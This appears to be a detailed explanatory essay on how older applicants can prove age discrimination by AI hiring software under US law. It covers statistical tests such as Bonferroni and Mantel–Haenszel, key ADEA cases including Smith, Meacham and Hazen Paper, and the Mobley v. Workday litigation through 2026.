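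The Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have rejected claims based on harm to an older subgroup of the over-40s. The Second Circuit objected in 1989 that any plaintiff could take their own age as the lower limit of a group and argue that the group had suffered. The Eighth Circuit did not believe that Congress meant to let people sue over a policy that was very favourable to the over-40s as a whole. It also worried that employers would have to equalise results among a "virtually infinite" number of age groups, and might start taking age into account to do so.

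Lawyers for employers mostly took the same side. NT Lakis, which had represented an employers' group in the case, called the Third Circuit's ruling "in defiance of common sense". K&L Gates' *Third Circuit Recognizes Disparate Impact Age Claim for 50-and-Older Subgroup of Employees* (2017) was more measured, warning that employers planning layoffs would find it harder to decide which age groups to check.

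The Third Circuit replied that judges can exclude manipulated statistics without banning the whole claim. It added that a disparity is never enough by itself, since plaintiffs must still show which practice caused it and employers can defend the practice as reasonable. The court did accept that the group may not have an upper age limit. A claim could not cover only people aged 50 to 55, for example, because a policy that favours even older workers is hard to describe as discrimination against the old.

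The Second Circuit had a point statistically. If a tool has no age bias and an auditor runs five independent tests at the 5% level, she has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Campion had tested five age groups, and the company's expert, James Rosenberger, said he should have used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. That would have lowered the limit to 1%, and none of Campion's results met it. Campion answered that he had chosen a few logical age steps instead of searching for a result, and that nearly all of the tests found differences in the same direction.

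The overlap between the groups weakens both arguments. Everyone over 55 is also over 50, so the tests were not independent and the Bonferroni correction was stricter than necessary. For the same reason, agreement between the tests was weaker evidence than agreement between tests of separate groups would have been. The Third Circuit did not decide who was right, but told the trial court to consider whether Campion's testimony rested on "good grounds", a lower standard than being correct.

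In the example above, the choice of correction makes no difference. Comparing the over-50s with everyone younger gives a z of 4.3, which would be significant even after dividing the 5% limit by a hundred. An auditor can avoid choosing a dividing line by testing whether the selection rate falls as age rises. Numbering the three age groups 1, 2 and 3 and testing for a trend gives a z of about 2.9. With exact ages, she could use logistic regression, one of the methods the Third Circuit mentions. This is a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. It should allow a curved relationship between age and selection, because the rate in this example rises with age before it falls.

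The same kind of masking can occur when a tool treats older women and older men differently. In the Eightfold study, Deepseek R1's lowest ratio was 0.850 for groups defined by sex and 0.809 for groups defined by race, but 0.620 for groups defined by both. Part of that fall would happen with any tool, because the last figure compares the lowest of 14 groups with the highest, and the more groups there are, the further apart the extremes will be by chance.

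An employer can check its own tool before the courts agree. It can decide in advance to look at applicants over 40 and over 50, and at men and women separately, and then report all the results, including unremarkable ones.

### Pooling employers and jobs

Few employers have a thousand applicants for one job, so auditors often combine data from many postings or employers. Adding up the raw totals can show a disparity when none of the individual postings or employers has one, or hide a disparity that all of them have. In each of these two invented examples, two employers use the same tool, one with a strict cut-off and the other with a lenient one.

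| | Under 40 | 40 or over | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A, strict employer | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Example A, lenient employer | 250 of 500 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Example A, combined | 260 of 600 (43%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 0.46 |
| Example B, strict employer | 100 of 500 (20%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Example B, lenient employer | 60 of 100 (60%) | 126 of 300 (42%) | 0.70 |
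| Example B, combined | 160 of 600 (27%) | 138 of 400 (35%) | 1.29 |

In example A, neither employer's tool treats older people differently, but most older applicants applied to the strict employer. In example B, older applicants do worse at both employers but better in the totals, because most of them applied to the lenient one.

The remedy is to compare applicants within each posting and then add up the differences, which is called the Mantel–Haenszel method. For each posting, the auditor calculates how many older applicants would be expected to advance if the tool had chosen the same number of people without regard to age. At the strict employer in example B, 112 of 600 people advanced, so the expected number among the 100 older applicants was about 18.7, and the actual number was 12. At the lenient employer, the expected number was 139.5 and the actual number was 126. In total, about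 20 fewer older applicants advanced than expected, and z is 3.6. In example A, the same method finds no shortfall.

This method also helps when each posting has few applicants. If 4 of 12 younger applicants and 1 of 8 older ones advance for one posting, z is only about 1.0. If the same result occurs at twenty postings, the combined z is 4.6.

Even a correct pooled figure is an average. A tool could mark down older applicants severely at one employer in ten and not at all at the rest, depending on each employer's settings. Whether applicants can sue together may also depend on whether they faced a common practice. In Karlo, the Third Circuit upheld breaking up the group suit because the nine plaintiffs had held seven job titles at five locations, and at least six managers had separately chosen them for layoff. Applicants scored by the same software have a better argument that they faced a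 common practice, unless the settings differed so much that it was effectively several tools. An auditor can check this by calculating the shortfall for each employer before combining the results.

### Controls that help, and controls that remove the effect

Older and younger applicants for the same posting may still differ in their qualifications. Regression accounts for this by estimating how the chance of advancing varies with age among people who are alike in other respects, such as licences, degrees and required skills. It works like the licence example near the start of this section, but can handle many characteristics at once. If fewer older applicants know a programming language that the job requires, controlling for knowledge of that language shows how much of the gap in advancement rates this difference explains.

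Controlling for a proxy for age can hide an age disparity. The earlier tool, which responded only to degree dates, advanced 180 of 600 younger applicants and 96 of 400 older ones, which gives a z of about 2.1. If the employer's expert controls for whether the degree is recent, she will find that 30% of each age group advanced among people with recent degrees. Nobody under 40 had an old degree, so she cannot compare age groups among people with old degrees. She can therefore report that age had no effect once she took degree dates into account, even though the tool passed over just as many older applicants.

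If an expert controls fully for every input to a tool that never receives age, the estimated effect of age will be zero, even if the tool rejects everyone who graduated before 2000. The tool calculates scores only from its inputs, so two applicants with the same inputs get the same score, however old they are. The result shows only that the tool doesn't use age directly, which nobody disputed.

Controlling for a proxy can also hide an age effect without removing it. Suppose human recruiters know applicants' ages and mark older people down directly, and an expert adds years since graduation to the regression. In the earlier example, years since graduation accounted for 85% of the variation in age. With only the other 15% left for estimating the age effect, the margin of error becomes 2.6 times as large, and the expert would need nearly seven times as many applicants to bring it back down.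 A non-significant result would then be very weak evidence that the recruiters ignored age.

Years of experience is the hardest control to judge, because an employer may have good reason to care about it. In the earlier table of invented scores for the accounting job, experience raised the score and an old degree lowered it, so controlling for experience would reveal the penalty for the old degree. But if a tool deducts points for more than seven years of experience, controlling for experience would hide that deduction. Whether to control for experience therefore depends on how the tool uses it, which an auditor can test with matched résumés before running the regression.

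A sensible rule is to control for qualifications that the job would require even if the tool did not exist, and never for the grade the tool gives an applicant. If the two sides disagree about a control, an analyst can report the results with and without it. Leaving out a control does not usually make the analysis inadmissible. The Third Circuit quoted a 1986 Supreme Court decision that omitting variables normally affects how persuasive an analysis is, not whether a court may hear it.

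## What an older applicant must prove under US law

If the accountant's statistics suggest that the tool disadvantages older applicants, but nobody at the company meant to disadvantage her, her claim is for disparate impact. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, set out the requirements for such a claim in *Bolden-Hardge* (2023), a religious discrimination case. The plaintiff must show a significant disparity affecting a protected group, identify the specific practice at issue, and show that the practice caused the disparity. Judge Lin applied the same requirements to age in her 2025 order in the Mobley case.

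Even if the applicant proves all this, the employer can still win by proving that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age. In some parts of the country, a court may dismiss her claim at the start because she is an applicant, not an employee.

### More than one person's rejections

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. In January 2024, a court dismissed his first complaint. The law firm Proskauer (2024) reported that the court found his own experience was not enough to show that a specific practice had caused a broad disparity.

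A hundred rejections are limited evidence of age discrimination because they can happen by chance. Someone with a 3% chance of success on each application has about a 5% chance of failing a hundred times in a row, and with millions of people applying for jobs, this will happen to some of them. The applicant needs to show a gap between older and younger applicants' results that is too large to put down to chance.

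An applicant bringing a disparate impact claim doesn't have to prove that she was qualified for each job. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that qualification is an element of disparate treatment claims but not of disparate impact claims. She accepted, however, that a pool mixing qualified and unqualified people might make a disparity harder to prove at trial, and that an applicant's qualifications could affect whether she can seek damages. An applicant who only wants the court to stop the practice needs to show that the practice denied her the chance to compete on equal terms and that she intends to apply again.

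### The tool, a feature or an input

An older applicant must identify a fairly specific practice that caused the disparity. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), older police officers challenged a pay plan that gave proportionately larger raises to officers with less than five years of service. Most officers over 40 had served longer. The officers lost, partly because they showed little more than that the plan was less generous to older workers, and did not identify a test, requirement or practice within it that caused the difference.

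The accountant could challenge the whole tool, a feature such as Candidate Skills Match, or an input such as graduation year. An input is the clearest target, but she may not know which one caused the harm. Even if she does, removing it may hardly change the scores, because other résumé details contain some of the same information. An employer could then argue that the input had almost no effect.

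Since 1991, Title VII, which covers race and sex, has let a plaintiff treat a whole decision process as one practice if they show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. Congress did not add this provision to the ADEA.

A court could reach much the same result by treating the tool's score as the practice being challenged. Courts do this with written tests, where a plaintiff need not say which question caused the harm. Judge Lin came close to this in 2025 when she called Workday's AI recommendation system a "unified policy". But she was ruling on allegations at an early stage, and she left Workday free to show later that its AI does not work in a unified way. If the three features in dispute are as different as Workday says, separate claims about each would make more sense than one claim about "the AI".

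The U.S. Supreme Court case *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), which involved human scoring, suggests how an expert could be more specific. A company that ran a nuclear laboratory had to cut jobs, so managers scored their staff for performance, flexibility and critical skills. The company added points for years of service and used the totals to decide who lost their jobs. Of the 31 salaried employees it laid off, 30 were at least 40. The workers' expert testified that chance would rarely produce such a result. He also testified that the scores for flexibility and critical skills, over which managers had the most discretion, had the strongest statistical ties to the outcomes.

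An expert with access to a screening tool could do the same with its components, such as the skills match, the seniority rating and the recency weighting. It seems safest for an applicant to name the tool's score as the practice and also name the responsible components, in case the court wants more detail.

The applicant also has to consider whether the practice is the employer's or the vendor's. Judge Lin said that software that only applies an employer's own criteria is like a spreadsheet that the employer sorts by age. If an employer sets a filter to reject applicants with degrees from before 2000, the filter is the employer's practice, even though the vendor's software sends the rejection.

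### Causation when a recruiter acts after the score

Suppose a tool gives an A to 40% of younger applicants and 25% of older ones. If recruiters interview half of the people with an A and 5% of everyone else, 23% of younger applicants and 16% of older ones get an interview. If recruiters instead ignore the grades and interview 20% of applicants at every grade, 20% of each age group gets an interview, and the grades have not reduced older applicants' chances.

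It helps an applicant to show that recruiters act on the tool's grades. A good test compares applicants just above and just below the line between two grades. Their scores are nearly identical, so if the interview rate jumps at the line, the grade is the likely reason. A high interview rate among applicants with an A isn't enough, since recruiters might have liked the same résumés without seeing a grade. Logs of which applications recruiters opened are also useful, because a recruiter can't have formed an independent view of a résumé that nobody read.

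Another way to test causation is to compare results with a feature on and off. Workday has used a rough version of this comparison in its defence. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes in their declarations, rejection or silence, for the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from a rejection alone that the software caused it. But it is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because most job applications fail at any employer, and people with many rejections are the most likely to join such a suit. Comparing the age gap in selection rates with and without the features would be more informative. If an employer advanced 30% of younger applicants and 27% of older ones before it turned the feature on, and 30% and 22% afterwards, the feature probably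 added about 5 percentage points to the gap, as long as nothing else changed.

Courts have not settled how much of this an applicant must prove. Under the 2025 order, the injury occurs when the tool scores an applicant, because the plaintiffs allegedly had to compete on "unequal footing" however much weight each employer gave the recommendation. On that view, a recruiter's later decision matters more to what an applicant can recover than to whether the tool caused a disparity. Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers made the decisions, so responsibility can only be judged job by job. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Judge Lin has yet to rule on these arguments.

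### Why age claims are narrower than race claims

*Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) limits the use of disparate treatment law against proxies for age. Hazen Paper fired a 62-year-old shortly before his pension would have vested. The Supreme Court held that acting on an employee's years of service is not the same as acting on his age. The two usually rise together, but a younger worker may have served longer than an older one who joined recently.

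Graduation year differs from age in the same way, because some people graduate late. It is therefore hard to base a disparate treatment claim on a model that has learned, without anyone intending it, to mark down applicants who list "BA, 1994". The Court left room for such a claim when an employer picks a factor because it expects that factor to single out older people. This would cover a manager who rejects applicants with pre-2000 degrees to get a younger team.

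After *Hazen Paper*, some appeals courts concluded that the ADEA covered only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Smith*. Justice Stevens's lead opinion drew on the 1965 Secretary of Labor report that led to the ADEA. The report found little dislike of older workers but many arrangements that shut them out indirectly. For example, requiring a high school diploma could exclude older people whose years of experience had taught them as much. A screening tool that undervalues an old qualification could have a similar effect.

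But the Court held that disparate impact is narrower under the ADEA than under Title VII. The ADEA allows employers the defence that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and Congress strengthened Title VII in 1991 without making the same changes to the ADEA. The Court thought there was reason to treat age differently because it is fairly often relevant to a person's capacity for certain kinds of work.

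| | Race, under Title VII | Age, under the ADEA |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer must prove | The practice is job-related and a business necessity | The practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age |
| A less harmful practice would work as well | The applicant can win if the employer refuses to adopt it | The employer can still win if its own practice is reasonable |
| The parts of the process can't be separated | The court may treat the process as one practice | The statute has no equivalent provision |
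| Applicants from outside the company | The statute names them | Courts disagree about whether they can sue |

In *Meacham*, the U.S. Supreme Court relieved older workers of part of their burden of proof. The appeals court had ruled for the laboratory because the workers had not proved its reasons unreasonable. The Supreme Court held that the employer must instead persuade the judge or jury that the factor it relied on was reasonable. If the evidence on that question is evenly balanced, the employer loses.

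The opinion also means that an employer can't win a disparate impact case by proving that its tool never received anyone's age. The Court explained that everyone in such a case already assumes that something other than age was at work, and that the dispute is about whether relying on it was reasonable.

The burden of proof matters more when nobody can explain the tool. An employer using a grader like Dayforce's, whose factors customers can't change, may have to defend a comparison of work histories it did not choose. The employer would need the vendor's help to show what the comparison does and why that is sensible.

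### Whether a graduation date or a career gap is a reasonable factor

In 2012 the EEOC issued a rule explaining the defence. The factor must be objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of a prudent employer mindful of its duties under the ADEA. The practice must be reasonably designed to serve a legitimate business purpose, and the employer must apply it in a way that reasonably achieves that purpose.

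The rule lists several considerations, none of them decisive:

- how closely the factor relates to the stated purpose
- whether the employer defined it accurately and applied it fairly
- how far the employer limited supervisors' subjective judgments
- whether it assessed the effect on older workers
- how much harm the practice did, and what the employer did to reduce it

Anyone relying on the rule should check that it is still in force, since the EEOC has been withdrawing other guidance on disparate impact. Even if the rule is in force, courts no longer have to defer to it.

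An employer would find it hard to defend penalizing the accountant for her old graduation date, even if it wanted people who know current accounting standards. A degree from 1994 is very weak evidence of whether she has kept up, and a current licence or a short test would be much better evidence. The software company would have a stronger defence, because recent graduates had learned a language that older ones mostly had not, so the date has some connection to the work.

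Whether a penalty for career gaps is reasonable depends on which gaps count. Skills can fade during a long break, so it may be reasonable to give less credit to someone who has been away from the field for the past four years. Penalizing a gap in 2003 has no clear purpose if the applicant has worked ever since. Counting old gaps is also why the penalty falls more often on older people, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

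Experience caps may be the easiest to defend. In *Smith*, the Court called the city's reliance on seniority and position "unquestionably reasonable", because the city wanted junior officers' pay to match what nearby employers offered. A company that caps experience at seven years because the job is junior and pays a junior salary could make a similar argument. Its argument would be weaker if the tool had learned the cap from training data, because nobody would have had a purpose for the cap when the tool began applying it.

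A vendor or employer might then answer that the factor was predictive. The strength of this defence depends on what the model was trained to predict. If it was trained to predict who was interviewed, the result shows only that past recruiters preferred people without the factor. Recruiters who marked older people down would produce the same result, and a model could predict their choices very accurately even if those choices had nothing to do with who does the job well.

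The defence is stronger if the label is a fair measure of job performance, but the accuracy of the whole model still doesn't justify each of its inputs. The employer could retrain the model without graduation year and compare the results. Suppose the share of correct predictions falls from 71% to 70%, while the selection rate for older applicants rises from 22% to 27%. In a race case, the retrained model would be strong evidence of a less harmful alternative. In an age case, it doesn't defeat the defence by itself, but it makes the original model harder to call reasonable, because using graduation year added only one percentage point of accuracy and lowered the selection rate for older applicants by five.

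A factor may also be predictive only because it stands in for age, which an expert can check by adding age to the model, as described earlier. If that is the case, an applicant could argue that the employer is really assuming that older people do worse, which is the kind of assumption the ADEA exists to stop. An employer that wants to rely on age itself must meet a separate, much stricter test by showing that doing so is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business.

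The employer would cite *Meacham*, which expressly allows reasonable factors that fall more heavily on older workers. But a factor with no predictive value of its own seems unlikely to count as reasonable. *Hazen Paper*, *Smith* and *Meacham* do not settle whether it could, because in all three cases people had chosen the factors and could explain why.

### Whether applicants can bring the claim at all

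Two federal appeals courts have held that outside applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA. Both cases involved hiring criteria much like those a screening tool might apply. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2016), the company's guidelines told résumé reviewers to look for people two or three years out of college and to avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. In *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp.* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer applied for a job that asked for at least three years of experience but no more than seven. Because the courts ruled that the applicants couldn't bring these claims, neither decided whether such limits were reasonable under the ADEA.

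The dispute is about two neighbouring paragraphs of the ADEA. Paragraph (a)(1) forbids employers to "fail or refuse to hire" someone because of age. Justice Stevens wrote in *Smith* that this paragraph does not cover disparate impact. Paragraph (a)(2) does cover it. That paragraph forbids an employer to sort or restrict "his employees" by age in a way that costs "any individual" a chance at work, or that could "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee".

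Employers stress the words "his employees" and "status as an employee". The word "otherwise" suggests that losing an opportunity is one way of harming a person's status as an employee, and an outside applicant has no such status. The ADEA's paragraph on labor unions refers to a person's status as an employee or an applicant, so Congress knew how to include applicants. In 1972 Congress added applicants to the matching paragraph of Title VII, but it never did so in the ADEA.

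Applicants stress the words "any individual". In *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017), a suit over the accounting firm's recruitment of junior staff, a judge in the Northern District of California reasoned that Congress would not have used those words if it had meant only employees. The judge also relied on *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court first allowed disparate impact claims over race. The Supreme Court interpreted the same wording in Title VII before Congress added applicants to that law in 1972, and it described the unlawful tests as a condition of "employment in or transfer to jobs". A Senate committee said at the time of the amendment that it only declared existing law.

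AARP and AARP Foundation (2026), which campaign for older Americans, added in a brief supporting the Mobley plaintiffs that the Supreme Court has read "employees" elsewhere in Title VII to include people who are not current employees.

The employers' reading fits the surrounding text better, but it leads to strange results. If the accountant and a 54-year-old who already works for the company applied for the same vacancy, and the same tool marked both down for an old degree, only the employee could bring a disparate impact claim. It is hard to see why Congress would have wanted that in a law meant to help older people find work.

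Workday asked Judge Lin in January 2026 to follow the two appeals courts. Its newest argument relied on *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended *Chevron* deference, the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang quotes Workday's claim that *Rabin* had relied on deference to the EEOC and was "no longer valid". Workday also pointed out that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass bills adding applicants to the ADEA.

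Judge Lin rejected both arguments on March 6, 2026. According to HR Dive, she found that *Rabin* had not depended on deference. She also held that, under the 1944 case *Skidmore v. Swift*, a court may still give weight to an agency's view if it is persuasive, and she found the EEOC's longstanding view that applicants can sue persuasive. On the failed bills, she noted that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. A failed bill can mean many things, and Congresswoman Sylvia Garcia, who sponsored one of these, said that the ADEA already protected job seekers and that the two appeals court rulings had created a loophole.

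Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, called Workday's arguments "sketchy" and summed up the ruling as "not much, carry on". "Sketchy" seems right for the arguments based on *Loper Bright* and the failed bills, but it understates the strength of the argument from the statute's wording, which persuaded two full appeals courts. *Rabin* is a trial court decision, which other judges need not follow. The weight courts give an agency's view under *Skidmore* depends partly on the agency's consistency, so the EEOC's view would count for less if the agency changed its position.

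*Smith* looks fairly secure even though *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*. Only four justices in *Smith* concluded for themselves that the ADEA allows disparate impact claims, and Justice Scalia supplied the fifth vote by deferring to the EEOC under *Chevron*. But the Court said in *Loper Bright* that it was not calling into question earlier holdings that relied on *Chevron*, and it had already built on *Smith* in *Meacham*.

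On March 27, Workday asked for permission to appeal the applicant ruling immediately. Federal appeals normally wait until a case is over, but a judge can allow an early one on an important and disputed question of law if it may end the case sooner. Judge Lin refused. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported in July that she did not think an appeal would "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", since the two sides were still exchanging evidence and the plaintiffs had filed a new complaint. The Ninth Circuit therefore might not consider the question until after a final judgment.

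For now, an applicant's rights depend partly on where she sues. *Kleber* binds federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and *Villarreal* binds those in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The Mobley collective is nationwide, so it can include people who could not bring the same claim in their home state's federal courts. Applicants may also be able to sue under state law. The Mobley plaintiffs have added age claims under California's employment discrimination law, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, and those claims don't depend on how courts read the ADEA.

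## How courts have handled suits over screening software

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. According to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, his was the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening software. Almost four years later, no judge has decided whether Workday's tools put older applicants at a disadvantage. The rulings so far have mostly settled whom the plaintiffs can sue, which claims they can bring, and how large a group can sue together. Judges have made these rulings with very little evidence about how the tools affect applicants.

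### What Mobley alleged

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service since 2010. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and been turned down for all of them.

Mobley's complaint, as summarised in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), points to a proxy for each of three protected attributes. For age, the proxy was his 1995 graduation and long work history. If he finished college at about 22, he was about 44 when he began applying. For race, it was his attendance at Morehouse, a historically Black college. For disability, it was the Workday-branded assessments and personality tests that many of the jobs required. Mobley says that people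 with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on them.

Some of these proxies reveal more than others. A Morehouse degree makes an applicant's race and sex almost certain, and a degree earned in 1995 is a good guide to age. A personality test score is much weaker evidence of a disability such as depression, because many people without depression will give similar answers.

Some rejections came quickly and at odd hours. Mobley applied for a customer service job at Unum, an insurer, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected 55 minutes later. He also applied to Hewlett Packard for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there, and the company rejected him the following month.

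A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that nobody read the application, but it doesn't show that an AI model rejected it. Unum could have used a simple automatic filter, like the relocation question described earlier. Its settings for that job would show whether it had.

### Why Workday can be sued for its customers' hiring

The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the court found too little to suggest a broad disparity and held that he had not shown why a software vendor should be liable for other companies' hiring. Mobley refiled with more detail about his applications. The EEOC supported him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

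In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the main part of the new complaint go ahead. She had no evidence to weigh at that stage, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint assumes its factual allegations are true and asks whether they plausibly show a violation of the law.

Mobley argued that Workday was liable as an employment agency, as an agent of its customers, or as an indirect employer. Judge Lin rejected the employment agency theory because such agencies find workers for employers, whereas Mobley had found the jobs himself and came across Workday only when he applied. She accepted the agent theory, so she did not need to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer.

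The ADEA, Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) all define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Judge Lin concluded that a company can itself be liable if an employer delegates to it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She relied partly on a 1982 case about a benefits administrator whose mortality tables resulted in higher retirement payments for men than for women. The appeals court in that case had looked at what the employer delegated, without asking whether a clerk or a computer did the calculations, and Judge Lin saw no reason to treat AI differently.

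Workday replied that the word "agent" only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. Judge Lin held that this argument came too late because Workday first raised it at the hearing, but she also explained why she disagreed. The Ninth Circuit had ruled in 1993 that individual supervisors are not liable as agents, partly because Congress had exempted small businesses and so was unlikely to have wanted individual employees to be liable. Lin found that this reasoning does not apply to a large outside company.

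At the hearing, the judge asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. It seemed that if the vendor were not liable as an agent, nobody would be liable in that case.

This is a strong argument for holding vendors responsible for deliberate discrimination, but a weaker one for disparate impact, because an employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing what its software does. The practical case for suing the vendor is better, because Mobley would otherwise have to bring separate claims against dozens of companies that had each rejected him once or twice.

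Whether Workday acted as its customers' agent is still a question of fact. Judge Lin accepted the allegation that customers had delegated part of their decision-making to Workday's tools, but Workday says the customers kept control. If a customer's own rule rejected an applicant, Lin's reasoning would not make Workday liable for the rejection.

### Recognising age without intending to discriminate

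Judge Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had intentionally discriminated based on race and age. Her reasons apply to any tool that has no age field but receives résumés with dates on them.

Workday argued that Mobley had not disclosed his protected attributes to the employers. Judge Lin disagreed, finding it plausible that the tools could identify him as over 40 from his 1995 degree and long work history. But Mobley had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday wanted its tools to exclude older people. He said that the company knew about their discriminatory effects, but under Ninth Circuit precedent, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Mobley can ask to revive the intentional discrimination claim if Workday's documents show intent.

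The disparate impact claims based on race, age and disability survived. Judge Lin compared Mobley's rejections to one employer rejecting more than a hundred qualified applicants like him. She thought his rejections were even more telling because they came from many employers in different industries. She also considered the timing of the rejections, the alleged bias in Workday's training data, and published research on biased algorithms.

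The comparison makes Mobley's evidence look stronger than it is. He presumably sent much the same résumé each time, so a single weakness in it could have led to many of the rejections, whereas a hundred different applicants would have different résumés. His record also can't be used to separate the effect of age from that of race or disability, because all three could have counted against him.

Figures that emerged later suggest how unusual his record is. The plaintiffs cited a Workday witness who testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024, and that employers made more than 27 million job offers. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a radio station's summary of a Reuters report, gives these figures. That is about one offer for every 13 applications.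 If each of a hundred applications independently had that chance, the probability of getting no offers would be about one in 2,700.

The calculation is weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems, because the average presumably includes jobs that hire a large share of their applicants. The odds are much worse for an office job that attracts hundreds. The calculation also ignores that a weak résumé hurts an applicant with every employer. At this stage, Judge Lin only had to decide whether discrimination was a plausible explanation, without ruling out the others.

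### One question for every applicant

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily approved a collective action for the age claim. Each member of a collective action must choose to join, and the members must be "similarly situated", meaning alike in some way that matters to the outcome of the case. Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually check this twice. The first check is lenient, and passing it only allows the plaintiffs to notify others who might want to join. The second check, after the two sides have exchanged evidence, is much stricter.

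Judge Lin had evidence this time, but none of it compared older and younger applicants' results. Mobley relied on his complaint and declarations from four other people over 40, who said they had sent hundreds of applications through Workday and received almost nothing but rejections. Workday submitted excerpts from the plaintiffs' depositions, four written answers and one declaration.

Workday wanted the judge to demand more from the plaintiffs because the exchange of evidence had already begun. She refused, partly because a stricter test would reward a company for holding back important documents until after the court's first review.

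The judge approved the collective mainly because all its members shared the question of whether Workday's AI recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40. The same statistics and account of how the system works would answer that question for all of them. She wrote that "their claims rise and fall together", a phrase from an earlier age case against San Francisco.

Workday objected that the effect of its tools might vary between employers. In response, Judge Lin cited a sex discrimination case against Costco. Costco had pointed out that some of its regions showed no sign of a problem, but the court accepted a nationwide analysis because the company's promotion practices came from top management.

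The comparison with Costco depends on Workday's system being equally uniform. If customers set up the features in very different ways, a nationwide figure could mix tools that penalise older applicants with tools that don't. Judge Lin left the question of uniformity for the second check.

Workday also argued that the collective had no members, because its software doesn't recommend anyone. Judge Lin pointed to the company's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". She thought an applicant whose skills match was rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, but left the two sides to work out whether "fair" or "good" would count too. Their answer affects both who can join and the tool's selection rates. If only "low" counts as failing, every age group will have a higher selection rate than if anything below "strong" does, and the gap between groups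 may also be different.

Workday also raised the size of the group. It said its customers had used the software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period, so hundreds of millions of people might be eligible to join. Judge Lin replied that the estimate ignored the limits on who could join, and that being accused of discriminating against a great many people was no reason not to notify them about the suit.

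Workday added that it had no way of knowing which applicants were over 40. Judge Lin thought graduation years and work histories would often be enough to identify them. A screening tool could use the same details to treat older applicants differently without being given their ages.

### More tools, and 15,000 people

Workday bought HiredScore in April 2024, more than a year after Mobley sued, which brought its Spotlight and Fetch tools into the dispute. According to a letter the two sides filed in July 2025, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, Spotlight considers the job's title and description and the locations of the job and the candidate, among other things.

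Workday wanted to keep people scored by the HiredScore features out of the case, arguing that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms. On July 29, 2025, Judge Lin ruled against Workday and ordered it to list the customers that had turned the features on, HR Dive reported. She left the differences between the products for the second check. The ruling made more people eligible to join the case, but it gave Workday a better argument that they had not all faced the same system.

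The court then had to find these people. In its *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025), it set out a procedure with three stages:

1. Applicants fill in an online form listing the employers they applied to through Workday since September 24, 2020. They only need to know that they were over 40 when they applied.
2. An outside administrator checks those employers against Workday's list of customers that used its AI features. Anyone with a match can join.
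3. The two sides ask the employers whether the AI features recommended each person who joined.

Judge Lin had the plaintiffs advertise the case on social media at their own expense rather than on Workday's platform. She approved the final notice plan in December 2025, and more than 15,000 people have since joined.

The second stage checks employers rather than individual applications, so someone a company rejected in 2021 could pass even if the company didn't turn on Candidate Skills Match until 2024 and the feature never scored them. Judge Lin therefore made eligibility preliminary and told applicants that the court might still dismiss them from the case. She also ruled that the plaintiffs would eventually have to prove that Workday's AI had not recommended the members of the collective for hire.

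### The applicant data and Workday's own tests

To prove their case, the plaintiffs suing Workday need records that mostly belong to its customers. In May 2025, Judge Lin expected that Workday could probably get the data it needed to notify people. Its contracts barred it from looking at applicants' confidential information except under a court order.

A year later, in the May 2026 order described earlier, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided that this exception did not give Workday control of the data. CDF Labor Law (2026), a law firm, quotes the contract, under which each customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content". The two decisions don't strictly conflict, because Judge Lin was deciding whether notice was feasible and Judge Beeler was applying the rule on requests for documents. But Judge Beeler's decision left the plaintiffs to seek the records from the employers.

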